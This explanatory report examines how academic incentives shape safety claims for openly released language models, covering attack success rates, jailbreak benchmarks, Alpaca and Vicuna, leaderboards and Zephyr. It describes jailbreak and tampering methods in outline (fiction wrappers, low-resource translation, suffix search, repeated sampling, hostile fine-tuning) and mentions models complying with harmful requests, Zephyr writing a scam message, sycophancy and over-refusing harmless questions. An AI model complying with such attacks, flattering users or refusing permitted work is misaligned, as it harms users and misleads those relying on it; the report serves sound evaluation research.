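# How academic incentives shape safety claims for openly released language models

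## What a university group releases, and what it gains from calling it safe

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba publish many of them, and so do university groups. The university models are mostly small, between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and often come with a safety claim, which is a public statement that the model avoids, refuses or resists some kind of harmful use or behaviour. These claims usually describe the model as "aligned", "safe" or "hard to misuse".

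Because the weights are public, people outside the group can check such a claim, and some claims have turned out to be too strong. A failed test shows only that a claim was wrong, and evidence about what led the authors to make it is much harder to find. A popular explanation, which may well be right, is that academia rewards strong wording with accepted papers, leaderboard places and downloads.

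### From a company's base model to a conference paper

A university group usually starts with a base model whose weights a company has published. The company has pretrained this model, which means training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The group downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model by training it further on a far smaller set of examples. These might be instructions with good answers, pairs of answers with a note of which one people preferred, or harmful requests followed by refusals. During training, the group saves several versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and picks one to release.

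The group then runs its benchmarks and posts a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review. It uploads the weights, nearly always to Hugging Face, with a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, training, results and limits. It also submits the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. The order of these steps varies, but the public can normally read the preprint and the model card months before the reviewers finish. The same safety claim may appear in the abstract, the model card and a press release, worded differently in each.

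A shortage of computing power explains much of this. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips used to train models, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Between 70 and 80% used their GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Only 17% reported pretraining experiments with models under 1 billion parameters. The sample is small, and the survey spread by word of mouth and social media in April 2024, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

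In the same paper, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, would take 77 days on eight A100s, a GPU common in university clusters, even with every efficiency trick they tried. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of about the same size, the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, to refuse harmful requests under attack. That took 16 hours on eight A100s, less than a hundredth of the time.

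Universities now produce almost none of the field's top models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025, on a list that the research institute Epoch AI curates by criteria such as technical advance and citations. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities together made five. A university group is not going to release the most capable model of the year, but it can still release the first model of its size to do something specific. Resisting misuse is a good candidate, because a few hours of fine-tuning can change a model's scores and people well outside the field care about the result.

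Fine-tuning a company's model also limits what the group can promise. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which the company has already done, and fine-tuning mostly builds on that knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The group also can't fix a mistake in weights it has already released. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall released weights or make users adopt a corrected version.

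### Four things "safe" can mean

Suppose a group releases a 7-billion-parameter model called Heron, and its model card describes the model as "safe and aligned". Heron and its numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. The group could be basing that description on any of four different tests.

| What the words might mean | Test | Heron's result |
|---|---|---|
| It follows instructions | 200 ordinary requests | Useful answers to 190 (95%) |
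| It refuses plain harmful requests | 200 harmful requests, openly worded | Refuses 196 (98%) |
| It withstands jailbreaks | The same 200 requests, disguised | Refuses 80 (40%) |
| It withstands tampering | The 200 open requests again, after someone has retrained the model on harmful answers | Refuses 4 (2%) |

In its oldest and loosest sense, "aligned" means that the model follows the user's instructions instead of just continuing the prompt. This has little to do with preventing harm, since a model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. Refusal conflicts with following instructions, and a model that refused everything would score 100% in the second row but be useless, so the first two rows only mean much when read together.

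A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is anything built into the model to stop harmful output. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests that look like the ones in its training set, and a jailbreak makes the request look like something else. The gap between Heron's second and third rows is realistic. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 50 harmful requests and used a second language model to grade the answers. The second model classified none of the answers as harmful when the requests were in plain words, and 25 as harmful when the same requests were wrapped in a science-fiction story.

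Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal signals so that its safeguards fail. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this, unlike someone who can only type into a company's chatbot, and the safeguards of open-weight models tend not to withstand it. A safety claim about such a model therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do. A threat model that covers only clever prompts leaves out the tampering that releasing the weights makes possible. Many releases leave it out. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

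The Heron team could therefore write "safe" based on the 98%, while a critic could write "unsafe" based on the 2%, and both would have their numbers right. Researchers do not agree on which sense is the default. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, and that other researchers increasingly question this. Looking beyond jailbreaks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings in how the benchmarks define and measure safety.

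### Counting successful attacks

The standard number in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. For n requests,

ASR = (1/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where cᵢ is 1 if a judge decides that the model complied with request i, and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Heron complied with 120 of the 200 disguised requests, so its attack success rate under that jailbreak is 120/200, or 60%. Lower is better for the defender.

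Two choices in the formula can largely determine the result. One is the number of attempts allowed per request. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, allowing 90 attempts raises the chance of success from 1% to about 60%, though the model is as safe as before. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in Meta's Llama 2-7B, using a language model to grade its answers. When they put each of 50 plain requests to it once, it gave no harmful answers. When they repeated each request 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

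A group also chooses the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, averaged over three models. A language model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help with the request. Whether a group wants to promote an attack or a defence, it can find a judge that favours its result without being dishonest, just by reusing the one from the previous paper.

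Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024 to standardise these evaluations. They had found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, and showed that changing how much the model was allowed to write could shift the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the answer length and supplies a trained judge and a common set of 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 400 are in text, on topics such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright, and 110 involve images. Developers may tune their systems on 100 behaviours but must leave the other 410 for the final test.

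HarmBench counts an attack as successful even when the content it produces is wrong. If someone asks for malicious code and the model tries to write it, the attack succeeds whether or not the code runs. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, so a high success rate does not measure harm done. All 18 attacks in their first comparison work through the model's input rather than by changing its weights. A good HarmBench score is therefore relevant to the second and third rows of Heron's table but not to the fourth.

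Their first comparison, across 33 models, found no model that resisted every attack and no attack that beat every model. They also spent 16 hours training their own model to withstand one automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that stops a model from refusing. That attack succeeded against their model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks of a different type, so "state-of-the-art robustness" was a fair description only if it named the attack.

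Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates, even on the same test set, can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and both measure it accurately. A rate after one attempt estimates something different from a rate after 90, and a rate is inaccurate if the judge wrongly counts translation as compliance. When an audit, a test by people who didn't write the original paper, reports a much higher rate than the paper did, the first things to check are whether the two rates estimate the same thing and whether both are accurate.

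### Three suspected pressures

The pressure to publish is the incentive people name most often. In *Position*, a paper on claims of "state-of-the-art" performance, Oh (2026) argues that careful authors lose out because reviewers must choose among thousands of papers and bold claims are easier to remember than hedged ones. Oh adds that conferences do not penalise authors whose claims exceed their evidence. At major venues, often more than 30% of papers claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts. These claims usually rest on a higher average score, so Oh tested that basis by comparing top models in pairs on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the higher-scoring model failed at least one modest test of real superiority, such as winning on most of the individual tasks.

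That is good evidence of a gap between words and results, but not of its cause. Oh asserts the role of publication pressure without measuring it. The paper is also about performance in general, so applying it to safety requires assuming that claims of "safe" follow the same pattern as claims of "state-of-the-art".

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores or user votes. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model the contest as a game. Each developer spreads its investment over several categories, such as mathematics and coding, and its payoff is roughly

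payoff = Σₖ wₖ × (chance of beating a rival in category k) − cost of investment

where wₖ is the weight of category k in the ranking. They had large companies in mind, but a university group has its own version of the prize. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) adds sub-rankings to a similar model, so that a developer with no hope of leading the whole table can still gain from coming first among, say, open-weight models.

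If a leaderboard gives safety no weight, developers gain nothing on it by working on safety. That gives them a reason to neglect safety, but it doesn't explain why they would exaggerate how safe their models are. Inflated claims may arise when a leaderboard ranks safety itself, because authors will then concentrate on defending against the particular attacks it tests. Authors may also present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) shows how easily that could happen. Across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with general ability and with the computing power used for training.

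Visibility on model hubs may be a third incentive to call a model safe. Hugging Face held about 2.67 million public models in February 2026, and users can sort search results by downloads or likes, so popular models get more popular. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning From the Best* that of roughly 967,000 models that were at least six months old and of substantial size, fewer than 67,000, about 7%, had at least two likes. Among those, the popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to preprints. One hypothesis is that a reader who spends only a few seconds on a card will respond better to a short, strong word like "safe" near the top than to a paragraph on threat models.

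Wu and colleagues measured 31 features of each model, but safety wording was not one of them. Their correlations also don't show that a longer card attracts users, since a well-known group with plenty of staff may write longer cards and be popular for other reasons. All three mechanisms give reasons why authors might want attention, but none comes with evidence that the word "safe" attracts it.

### Why else a claim might fail

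Authors may have made an honest mistake. Testing a safeguard means trying hard to break one's own work, and a group with four GPUs and a deadline will try fewer attacks, with fewer settings, than a determined outsider. A false claim suggests honest error if it matches the authors' own results, an outsider can identify the mistake, and the authors correct it promptly even when doing so hurts them. Honest errors should also sometimes make a safeguard look worse than it is. If nearly all the errors make safeguards look better, honest error is not the full explanation.

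Academic incentives can produce overstated safety claims even when no author exaggerates. Suppose twenty groups test twenty safeguards and report their results honestly, and conferences accept the five papers with the most impressive numbers. Some of those numbers will be impressive through luck, and later audits will produce lower ones. Looking for exaggeration in the papers' prose would not reveal this problem, because it comes from how the conferences select papers.

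Attackers also learn, so a safeguard that withstands every attack known in March may fail in September against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that safeguard. If the successful attack was new, the original claim may have been reasonable when the authors made it, provided they claimed only that the model resists the attacks they tried. If the attack was already in the literature and the authors left it out, the claim is much harder to excuse.

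Loose wording probably accounts for more overstatement than people expect. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 10,641 claims from ICLR and NeurIPS papers for overstatement, comparing each claim with the evidence in the same paper. Their case study found that overstatement often came from missing detail and surface phrasing. Readers can check a safety claim here by asking whether it is true under one of Heron's four rows. They also need to check its units. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often describe resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training, while outside testers break the defences within several hundred steps. These results may not conflict, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, 500 steps use 8,000 examples.

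Press releases and news coverage can also inflate a safety claim. A paper might report lower attack success on one benchmark, a university press office might then write "safer AI", and a newspaper might write "unhackable". Comparing the versions by date shows who first used the stronger wording, but blame can still be hard to assign. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that reviewers, funders and the public infer social benefits from machine learning papers whether or not the authors state them, and that the profession rewards such claims without making anyone defend them.

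The most direct evidence that academic incentives shape safety claims would be a change in wording that follows a change in reward while the results stay the same. Examples would be a preprint whose abstract grows bolder just before a deadline, a model card that adds the word "safe" when the group starts competing for downloads, or authors whose claims become milder after a conference changes its rules. Emails would also help, as would testimony from authors willing to explain what they cut and why. Comparison with other fields is cruder evidence, but it shows that promotional language can increase without model leaderboards or Hugging Face. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from US-funded biomedical research, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020.

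## Alpaca and Vicuna, 2023: strong claims about quality, modest ones about safety

In early 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, and any group with a few GPUs could try to fix that. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, recalled in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out.

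In March 2023, a Stanford team finished Alpaca and a team led from Berkeley finished Vicuna. Both teams claimed their models came close to OpenAI's in quality, but warned that they had not made them safe. These warnings fit poorly with the idea that academic incentives push authors to exaggerate safety.

### Alpaca: a $600 model and its warning

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), published on 13 March, describes a recipe that needed models from two companies. The base was Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the training examples came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a paid model from the GPT-3.5 family. Using 175 human-written instructions and answers as a pattern, the team had text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

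The five student authors tested Alpaca by comparing its answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, chance could move the win rate by about seven percentage points in either direction, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation was preliminary and limited in scale and diversity, but still concluded that the two models performed very similarly.

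Alpaca's developers wrote that "we have not designed adequate safety measures," so the model was not ready for general use. They listed falsehoods, toxic language and stereotypes among its faults, and printed an example of Alpaca writing fluent misinformation. They limited the model to academic research partly because of the inadequate safety measures, but also because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms ruled out using its outputs to build competing models. Since two of these three reasons were legal, the limit is weak evidence of caution. The safety warning is better evidence, because neither legal reason required it.

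Taori and colleagues put safeguards around the public demo. A filter blocked harmful content, and a watermark hidden in the text as a statistical pattern let others detect Alpaca's output. The researchers pointed out that people could get around both once the weights were public.

The team closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after the post. They cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose of publicising the research. The code stayed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By 2 April, according to The Stanford Daily, it had more than 17,500 stars, and more than 2,400 users had made their own copies to modify.

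### How GPT-4 arrived at 90%

Vicuna followed on 30 March. It came from LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

LMSYS's 2023 release post for Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title. The asterisk led to a note that the figure came from a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and that more rigorous work was needed.

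For that evaluation, the team had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, such as role play, coding and rough numerical estimates, and chose ten from each. They collected answers from five chatbots. Then they showed GPT-4 the answers of two chatbots at a time and asked it to give each answer a score out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Adding up the scores over all 80 questions gave these totals:

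| Vicuna's rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, not fine-tuned | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline figure comes from the last row:

relative quality = Vicuna's total ÷ ChatGPT's total = 638 ÷ 693 ≈ 92%

GPT-4 gave Vicuna about 8.0 points per question and ChatGPT about 8.7. The resulting ratio of 92% doesn't measure Vicuna's share of ChatGPT's ability, because even LLaMA without any fine-tuning scored 74% of Vicuna's total. The whole gap between a model that struggles with instructions and a popular chatbot therefore took up about a quarter of the scale. Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704 for the same 80 answers, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 saw beside them, a wider range than the 55-point gap between Vicuna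 and ChatGPT.

The order of the answers mattered too. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. Vicuna beat Alpaca 92.5% of the time in either position, so that claim is much better supported than the comparison with ChatGPT.

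GPT-4's bias toward the first answer probably lowered Vicuna's score. *Orca* (2023), a Microsoft paper that used the same method to claim 95% of ChatGPT's quality for another model, confirms the bias and notes that the Vicuna set-up put the reference model, ChatGPT, first. This looks like an honest error, since it probably worked against Vicuna.

The choice of questions may have helped Vicuna. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a memory-efficient way to fine-tune models, reports that Vicuna's 80 questions favoured open models while a larger set of 953 favoured ChatGPT. The same paper claims that its own best model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's quality, averaged over both orders of presenting the answers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Within a few months, at least three groups had announced that their models reached some percentage of ChatGPT's quality, each with GPT-4 as the judge. LMSYS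 later added a note to its post pointing readers to a more formal study of the method, the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena paper, but kept the headline.

The Vicuna post was as modest about safety as Alpaca's, though it covered the subject more briefly. The team wrote that they had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety or to reduce toxicity and bias. They limited the online demo to non-commercial use and filtered its users' inputs, but the filter did not apply to anyone who downloaded the weights.

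### Copying the style of ChatGPT

The best-known criticism of these quality claims came from Berkeley itself, two months later. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what a model gains from training on ChatGPT's answers. Seven of the eight authors had released a model of this kind themselves, Koala, and LMSYS had thanked three of them for advice on Vicuna.

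Gudibande and colleagues built imitation models from base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and varied the amount of ChatGPT text in the training. Most of the training examples came from ShareGPT, as Vicuna's did. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers wrote that this surprised them.

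Results differed on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation did work for a narrow skill. Training the same base model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score from 20 to 27.

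The broad training did transfer style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after the largest amount of it. ChatGPT, asked the same thing again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who don't know the subject and don't have time to look it up can easily mistake a confident, tidy answer for a correct one. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which is a problem for a method that relies on GPT-4 as the judge.

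Gudibande and colleagues showed that a model could earn such ratings even as its knowledge declined. They tested their own models rather than Vicuna, so they did not measure how far off the 90% was. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, had already told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was still the bottleneck.

Their one safety result was favourable. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that gives a model the opening of a text and checks whether it continues with toxic language. Models trained on more ChatGPT text produced less toxic output because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Refusing is partly a matter of style, so it transfers more easily than knowledge of Wikipedia.

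### Refusals that nobody had advertised

Alpaca's examples taught it much less about refusing. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), again including Hashimoto, found several popular instruction-following models "highly unsafe". Models trained only on general instructions sometimes answered openly harmful requests. Models trained on ShareGPT inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals. Vicuna, for example, declined to explain how to kill someone.

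Alpaca's warning was therefore accurate, while Vicuna's makers claimed somewhat less safety than they could have. The evidence that they understated it is thin, consisting of a few refusals and a toxicity test of similar models. Still, the theory about academic incentives predicts the opposite error, overstating safety.

Those inherited refusals also made Vicuna useful to jailbreak researchers, who need a model that refuses plain requests and whose weights they can inspect. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the string-searching attack that Mazeika and colleagues later trained a model to withstand. The attack got the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. This result doesn't contradict LMSYS's post. If anyone overstated Vicuna's safety here, it was Zou,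 Wang and colleagues, whose title described their targets as "aligned". Vicuna has remained a common target, and Nguyen and colleagues were still using it in 2026 for the translation attack described earlier.

Either team could have trained for safety with little extra work. Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred refusals, about 3% of the total, when training on 20,000 of Alpaca's instructions. This substantially reduced harmful answers without much effect on standard benchmarks, though with too many refusals the model began turning down harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. They published this six months after Alpaca, so the Alpaca team can't fairly be accused of ignoring a known fix. But the method needed only one more small batch of generated examples, and a team that badly wanted to call its model safe could have tried it.

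Taori and colleagues probably had little to gain from calling Alpaca safe. Kiela thought that Alpaca went viral partly because it was first, and the news was that students could seemingly match an OpenAI model for under $600. Admitting faults even helped the case for releasing Alpaca. Taori and colleagues argued that academics lacked a cheap model for studying falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic language, and Alpaca produced many examples of each.

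These releases count against the simple theory that academics exaggerate safety whenever they can. They fit a broader theory that authors make their boldest claim about whatever readers currently reward, which in March 2023 was resemblance to ChatGPT. But that theory is easy to fit to two cases after the fact, and Kiela was not on the Alpaca team.

### What happened to the warnings

Taori and colleagues repeated their warning in the README, the introductory file of Alpaca's code repository, writing that they had not yet trained the model "to be safe and harmless". In the same repository, Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* ruled out use in production systems. But tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, the group's own Hugging Face page for the weights, omitted the warning and had only a non-commercial licence and loading instructions.

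Direct copies of the README kept the warning, as on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software. People who wrote their own descriptions were less careful. Eric J. Wang, a recent Stanford graduate, reproduced Alpaca within five hours on a single consumer GPU, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. In *Instruct-tune LLaMA on consumer hardware* (2023), he offered a model "of similar quality to text-davinci-003" and marked it as for research, but didn't mention safety. A Hugging Face page titled *Alpaca-LoRA* repeats his description, including the comparison with text-davinci-003. A public demo of Wang's model on Hugging Face was still running on 2 April, twelve days after Stanford had closed its own demo, partly because of inadequate filters.

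Vicuna's 90% figure was also repeated without the qualifier "non-scientific". MBZUAI, the partner university, put the model at 90% of ChatGPT's "subjective quality" in its press release *Collaboration releases Vicuna*. The hosting company Replicate gave the same figure in *vicuna 13b* and named GPT-4 as the judge.

LMSYS's official page for a later version, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, lists research as the main use and has no section on limitations or safety. A reader has to follow a link to the 2023 post to find the warning. Hugging Face counted 77,794 downloads of that version in one month of 2026. The research label has lasted better than the warning, perhaps because it is so short. It also appears on the page for *llava v1.5 13b*, a model built on LLaMA and Vicuna that can interpret images.

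A handful of pages can't show how common this is. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's. When the licence changed, it usually became more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. They measured the length of the cards, not whether warnings were kept, but a card half as long could easily omit the original's caveats.

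## Leaderboards and what they reward

During 2023, the group behind Vicuna replaced its informal comparison with ChatGPT with two permanent public rankings, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Hugging Face started a third, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Makers of a small model could now quote a score and a rank instead of a percentage from their own informal test, but safety had very little effect on any of the three rankings.

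### How the three boards scored a model

MT-Bench has 80 ordinary requests in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, each with a fixed follow-up question. GPT-4 marks every answer from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced both rankings, LMSYS acknowledged that the work "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety". The group expected that the same method could measure honesty and harmlessness if the judge were given different instructions. The standard score covers only helpfulness, and because the requests are ordinary, the ability to tell which requests to refuse does not raise a model's score.

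On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports. It gives each model a rating R such that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%. Because beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, the method can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

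Safety affects an Arena rating only through users' preferences, and users tend to dislike refusals. The user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even when the refusals came with explanations. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. Neither study used Arena votes, so any estimate of how much a refusal lowers a model's Arena rating is a guess.

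The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face has since retired, ranked open-weight models by their average score on a set of standard benchmarks. In 2023 it began with four: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions). TruthfulQA was the closest of these to a safety test. It made up a quarter of the average at first, and a seventh after Hugging Face added three more benchmarks.

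### Zephyr and its "in-built alignment"

Hugging Face also built a model that did well on these tests, Zephyr-7B-beta, released in October 2023. Although Hugging Face is a company, a university group could have afforded the same training, which took two to four hours on 16 A100s. The model is useful for comparison because Hugging Face described a change to the training data that raised its score and probably made it less safe.

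In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model in two stages. They first trained it on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For the second stage they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to make the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the other.

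Hugging Face's model card *zephyr-7b-beta* reports that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. It also says the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when prompted to do so. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha*, for the previous version, makes the same statement.

Neither card gives the size of the boost. These are the scores that Hugging Face did publish:

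| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, first stage only | 7 billion | 6.64 |
| Zephyr, both stages, one pass through the preference data | 7 billion | 7.00 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 7 billion | 6.88 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, as released | 7 billion | 7.34 |
| Mistral's own chat model | 7 billion | 6.84 |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 |

No two rows show the same training with and without the removed material. The rise from 6.64 to 7.34 came from the preference training, and the model cards describe the removal for both alpha and beta. Hugging Face ran the experiment and reported the result directly, but readers can't tell whether the removal added 0.5 points or 0.05.

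It is also unclear what they removed. According to the paper, a model trained on all of UltraChat got its capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitals and filtered the data to focus on helpfulness. Much of the "in-built alignment" may therefore have been pointless disclaimers rather than refusals of dangerous requests. The card's warning suggests its authors thought the filtering had also removed some real caution. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr writes a scam text message on request and adds a note that it is for educational purposes.

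Zephyr is good evidence that a leaderboard score can reward a less cautious model, but poor evidence that leaderboards inflate safety claims, since Tunstall and colleagues wrote that their work did not consider whether the model produces harmful outputs. They did call Zephyr "an aligned version of Mistral-7B", meaning that it follows the user's intent. In the model card, Hugging Face describes removing the datasets' "alignment" and then having "further aligned" the model. A reader who knows only the safety sense of the word could be misled, though the card's first paragraph includes a safety warning.

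Replicate's copy of the model description, *zephyr 7b beta*, says that people should use the model only for educational and research purposes. Hugging Face's current card has no such clause, so the restriction may have been removed later. The card's licence permits commercial use.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA and Llama 2 70B Chat scored 44.9, although Meta had trained its model extensively to refuse harmful requests and Hugging Face had not done the same with Zephyr. Hugging Face could have made the much bolder claim that Zephyr was "more truthful than Llama 2", which would have summarized the benchmark accurately but been misleading about safety. It listed the score without making that claim.

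### Which safety benchmarks measure general ability

If a score like that doesn't measure safety, it may mostly measure the model's capability. *Safetywashing*, a study led from the non-profit Center for AI Safety with co-authors at five universities, tested a wide range of safety benchmarks for this. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The researchers began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differed most:

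capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. A large Mistral model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, Llama 2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −7.56.

They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is

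ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. Then ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

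| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that GPT-4 rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
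| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| String-searching attack | Resists the attack first used on Vicuna | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts collected from the internet | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
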